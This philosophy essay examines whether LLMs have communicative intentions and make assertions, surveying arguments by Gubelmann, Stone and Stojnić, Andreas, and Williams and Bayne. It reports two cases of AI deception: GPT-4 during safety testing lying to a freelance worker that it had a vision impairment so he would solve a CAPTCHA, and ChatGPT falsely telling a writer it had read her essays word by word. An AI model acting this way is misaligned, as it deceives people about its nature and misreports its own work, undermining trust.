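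Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general intention of this kind isn't enough. English speakers use "date" for both the day and the fruit, so an intention to speak as they do doesn't determine which one a speaker means. They also cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who observed that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. To keep a name's reference, a speaker has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from.

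The undemanding intention is also of limited use in the debate about style because it involves no audience. It might be enough to make "date" refer to a day, but it would not make "Don't worry" an attempt to comfort anyone.

### The argument from agency

In 2024 the philosopher Reto Gubelmann argued that LLMs do not speak because they do not act. His argument can be put in four lines:

1. A speaker must be able to perform speech acts, such as telling, asking and warning.
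2. Speech acts are actions, and actions require intentions.
3. LLMs have no intentions.
4. So LLMs are not speakers.

The argument depends mostly on its third line, for which Gubelmann offers a test. If the court's deadline is really Thursday, a clerk who wrote "Friday" might have made a mistake or might have wanted the woman to miss the deadline. Gubelmann thinks this distinction makes no sense for an LLM, which can only function or malfunction. He uses an idea of Kant's to explain how the LLM differs from the clerk. A watch gets its purpose from the watchmaker, while even a single-celled organism works to keep itself in existence and so has a goal of its own. He thinks LLMs are like the watch, although they may be a first small step towards non-biological organisms.

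*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes a case that challenges the test. During safety testing, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. The testers had prompted GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, and it wrote "I should not reveal that I am a robot." It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. This false statement served the task, so it was hardly a malfunction. The paper finds something analogous to a communicative intention here, in a limited sense.

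Gubelmann could answer that people set the task. But a court also sets its clerk's tasks, and the clerk still means what he tells the public. A defender of the argument has to add that the clerk took the job for reasons of his own, and that goals an agent takes from others must ultimately serve a goal of its own. The main dispute is over this addition, and anyone who accepts it will find no evidence of intention in anything GPT-4 wrote to the worker.

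In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn hold that a system can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and others can sanction it. Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that sanctions require other people to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and a loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It meets the first two conditions for sanctions, but nobody would say that it had been punished. Chatbots may meet them too, because developers train them on people's ratings. If the court's service gives the wrong deadline, its developers may retrain it, but on this view retraining isn't bad for the service.

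*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. It argues that understanding other minds requires a causal theory and that LLMs can't learn causal relations, so they can't form intentions about what a reader will believe. LLMs do well on many tests of such understanding, but the paper answers that they use a different mechanism from people. The results from *SimpleToM* are hard to reconcile with a complete lack of understanding, since one model predicted a character's behaviour nearly every time when reminded of what the character knew. The model could have learned such patterns from stories, but people's understanding of how beliefs lead to actions must also come from somewhere.

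### Meaning without a producer's intent

Stone and Stojnić set out the dispute over meaning as three claims that can't all be true:

- What chatbots write is meaningful.
- It can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
- Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, based on evidence about people. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third, and describe ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires.

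People often say things they didn't intend. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, has said something false and loses the point. A doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message he meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse tests a patient at four, she can fairly say she followed his instructions. In both cases the words kept their ordinary meaning without the intention that normally goes with them.

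Stone and Stojnić argue that even pronouns follow rules that a speaker's intention can't override. In "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her," readers can work out that "her" is meant to be Thatcher, but they still hear a mistake, as if the writer had called Reagan "her". If intentions fixed what pronouns refer to, the sentence should sound fine once the intention is clear.

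Stone and Stojnić's own account of word meaning is causal. A speaker produces one word rather than another that sounds the same because a particular entry in her mental vocabulary became active, and that entry has a history going back to whoever coined the word. When Sita said "bat", the active entry was the one for the animal, so what she said was false, regardless of any appeal to her intention. An LLM acquires something like such entries from its training text, so the "date" in the court's reply is the word for a day. Stone and Stojnić compare the LLM to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves although it doesn't intentionally follow the rules.

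The examples of slips show that a word can keep its meaning when a particular intention goes wrong, but everyone in them is a person who was trying to communicate something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept the examples and still insist that a speaker must at least intend to speak English. The chess program is a better example for Stone and Stojnić because it has no such intention in the background, although its builders did mean it to play chess.

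None of this gives the program an intention. Stone and Stojnić leave aside whether a chatbot itself means what its sentences mean, and they doubt that it does. The raters' preferences used to train a chatbot may not favour any particular message, and they reflect what raters in general liked, not what the current user believes. An intention also normally commits the person who has it and rules out some later choices, but it isn't clear that an LLM commits itself to anything.

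### Models of the people who write

Andreas describes LLMs as models of a text's likely author and illustrates the idea with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and a third believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author, who writes only what he or she believes. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small language model on them without author labels.

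The articles the model then wrote were mostly consistent, as a single author's would be. About 31 per cent fitted the first kind of author, 33 per cent the second, and the rest only the third. A linear probe of the model's internal state halfway through an article identified the kind of author 98 per cent of the time. When Andreas set the state to the average for the first kind of author, the model produced that author's beliefs 89 per cent of the time.

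Andreas denies that this model, as a whole, is an agent with communicative intent. Its articles contradict one another, so it has no view of its own about the invented world. The beliefs belong to whichever author it is imitating. But he also claims that the model's states representing an author's intentions are related to the text in the same way that a real agent's intentions are related to what the agent says.

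Whether that is enough for intention depends on one's theory of mind. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role, could say that a state in the model is an intention if it leads to "Send us form 12 by Friday" in the way a clerk's intention would. Others will compare the model with a novelist, who can work out what a clerk would say without wanting anyone to send in a form. Andreas claims only that such models have goals in the sense that a robot's planning software does.

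His reason for denying that the whole model is an agent is also weaker for a chatbot than for the encyclopedia. Developers train a chatbot to answer as one assistant with fairly stable views, so it contradicts itself less across conversations. That removes one obstacle to treating it as an agent, though consistency alone doesn't amount to having an aim.

### The borderline of assertion

Williams and Bayne think the question has no simple yes or no answer for chatbots. In favour of a yes, they note that informing people seems to be part of what chatbots are for, and that chatbots appear to switch between telling, asking, warning and pretending. Researchers assume a difference between telling and pretending when they complain that a chatbot has presented a falsehood as fact, since they don't complain in the same way about a falsehood in a story. And unlike a thermometer, a chatbot will usually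 defend a statement, explain it, or withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong.

Williams and Bayne raise four objections that they consider weighty: chatbots don't understand their words, have no beliefs or intentions, don't represent other minds, and aren't subject to the norms of assertion. Cappelen and Dever would answer that these demands come from theories too closely tied to human beings. Williams and Bayne reply that somebody would first have to produce a revised theory and show that it is better than the existing ones, which Cappelen and Dever have not done.

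Williams and Bayne base their own proposal on how children learn to assert things. A child doesn't go overnight from babbling to making statements she can answer for, so they argue that there must be something in between, which they call proto-assertion. They place at least some chatbots in this category. On this view, the court's reply is more than a pattern in the sand but less than a clerk's statement, and a study of style that could only classify communicative intent as present or absent would have no correct answer to give.

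The comparison with children has limits, because toddlers and chatbots may fall short of assertion in different ways. A toddler who says "juice" plainly wants juice but has yet to master the practice of making statements. A chatbot has mastered much of that practice, but it is unclear whether it wants anything.

### Whether theories of human speakers need revising

Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, also thinks that the usual theories fit LLMs badly. Pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, descends largely from Grice. Gvoždiak argues that it relies on assumptions specific to humans, and that researchers who use it to test LLMs overlook how different these systems are. He prefers the Rational Speech Act framework, a probabilistic approach that treats communication as optimisation.

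In its standard form, this framework gives the probability that a speaker with message *m* will choose utterance *u*:

P(u | m) ∝ exp(α [log L(m | u) − cost(u)])

L(m | u) is the probability that a listener who hears *u* infers *m*. The cost term might depend on the length of *u*, and α controls how consistently the speaker picks the best option.

Suppose the message is the Friday deadline, α is 1 and each word carries a penalty of 0.1. "Send it by Friday" always gets the message across, so its weight, at four words, is 1 × exp(−0.4) ≈ 0.67. "Send it soon" makes a reader think of Friday only one time in five, so its weight, at three words, is 0.2 × exp(−0.3) ≈ 0.15. The speaker will choose "Send it by Friday" about 82 per cent of the time.

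This formula suits LLMs because it requires no inner act of intending, and it resembles the reward for success and brevity that Vaduguru and colleagues used in their reference games. However, it describes how a speaker who already has a message to convey would choose words, and whether LLMs have such messages is the point in dispute. If a model's wording fits the formula, that is evidence that the model chooses words as such a speaker would, perhaps because its training rewarded this.

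Gvoždiak also complains that when researchers put an LLM in a human speaker's place and compare it with people, they pay less attention to what the human participant contributes. Users often have to supply the context that makes a conversation work. The woman, for instance, has to realise that "us" means the court and not the company that built the program. This complaint applies directly to the 2025 experiment.

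### Whose intent the reply carries

The word "us" also raises the possibility that the reply carries somebody's intent, but not the model's. There are several candidates.

| Candidate | Possible intent | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | To find out what to do | She didn't know the deadline, so she can't have meant to state it |
| The developer | To build a helpful assistant | The developer may never have heard of form 12 |
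| The court | To give the public correct information | Nobody at the court chose these words or knew of her case |
| The clerk whom the model imitates | To tell her the deadline and calm her down | There is no such clerk |
| The model | The same as the clerk's | It may be unable to intend anything |

The user is a much better candidate for the source of communicative intent when she asks for a text to send to someone else. If a woman has a chatbot write a letter to a judge, then reads and signs it, the letter carries her intent, even if the chatbot has none. Its formal style is also partly her choice, since she could have asked for a different one.

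The court seems the natural choice as the one communicating through the help service's reply. Williams and Bayne discuss a proposal by the philosopher Philip Nickel, who compares a talking machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. The father is making the request, even though the girl says the words. But he knew what he was asking for, whereas nobody decided in advance what the chatbot would write to this woman. Stone and Stojnić add that older programs don't raise this problem. When a bank's computer fills in a form letter, the bank's staff have already decided what it will tell each customer, even those they have never met.

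The court can still be responsible for the reply, because responsibility doesn't require that anyone intended these words. But Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that even if we treat chatbots as proxies, there are cases in which no person can properly answer for what the chatbot said. Responsibility would then seem to belong to the chatbot, so either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

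The last candidate for having the communicative intention, other than the model, is a character. Mallory (2023) compares talking to a chatbot to playing a game of make-believe. The woman can treat the reply as a clerk's without being deceived, and she can still learn the deadline from it, much as people learn from measuring instruments and scientific models. On this account, the kindness of "Don't worry" belongs to the clerk in the game, and it is no more evidence that the program is kind than a gentle character is evidence that the actor is gentle.

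This complicates the 2025 experiment, because one of its prompts told ChatGPT to pretend to be a college student. That essay should have reflected the imaginary student's communicative needs. It sounded like an encyclopedia instead, so ChatGPT portrayed the student badly, but an actor who performs badly may still have intentions of his own. A good performance would have shown the student's intentions as ChatGPT imagined them, not ChatGPT's own.

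### What each view implies for style

If Gubelmann is right that artefacts of this kind can't have intentions, then neither stylistic success nor stylistic failure can be evidence about intent, because under Bayes' rule a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. On this view, Dentella and colleagues didn't need to count words to conclude that ChatGPT has no communicative needs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view has the same consequence for style, but their second premise depends on claims about how LLMs work, so studies of models' internal states could in principle change the result.

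If playing the right functional role is enough for something to be an intention, style is evidence of intention to the extent that it shows something playing that role. The court's reply is very weak evidence, since a program could write "Don't worry" merely because raters liked reassuring openings. A researcher could test this by changing the facts of the case. If the service also writes "Don't worry" to people who have missed their last chance of a new hearing, the phrase is a stock opening. If it reassures only people who have no need to worry and warns the others, its wording depends on what the reader needs to know.

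Commitment would be harder to fake with a phrase. If the woman changed the subject and asked about parking, a service with something like the clerk's intention would answer her and then remind her about Friday. Keeping the same aim when the topic changes is evidence of commitment. Counting function words in separate essays can't detect this, since each essay is a single reply.

Even this would leave out part of Grice's definition, which requires the speaker to want the hearer to form the belief by recognising the speaker's intention. The clerk would write the same sentence whether he wanted the woman to rely on his word or expected her to check the court's website. Style alone can't show which is the case, so on a functional view researchers would have to look for a difference in the model's internal state.

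Stone and Stojnić's view implies that the style of a text can have its ordinary meaning without showing whether anything intended that meaning. In an example they discuss, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT called one of them "a stunning piece" without having retrieved it. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it replied "I am actually reading them—every word", which was false. Stone and Stojnić argue that critics can call this false only if the sentence has its ordinary meaning. The style had its ordinary meaning too. A writer would expect such warm, literary phrasing from an admiring reader, so by convention it conveyed that someone had read the essay closely and been moved by it. Nobody had, and Guinzburg could not tell from the wording whether anything in ChatGPT was trying to make her think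 so.
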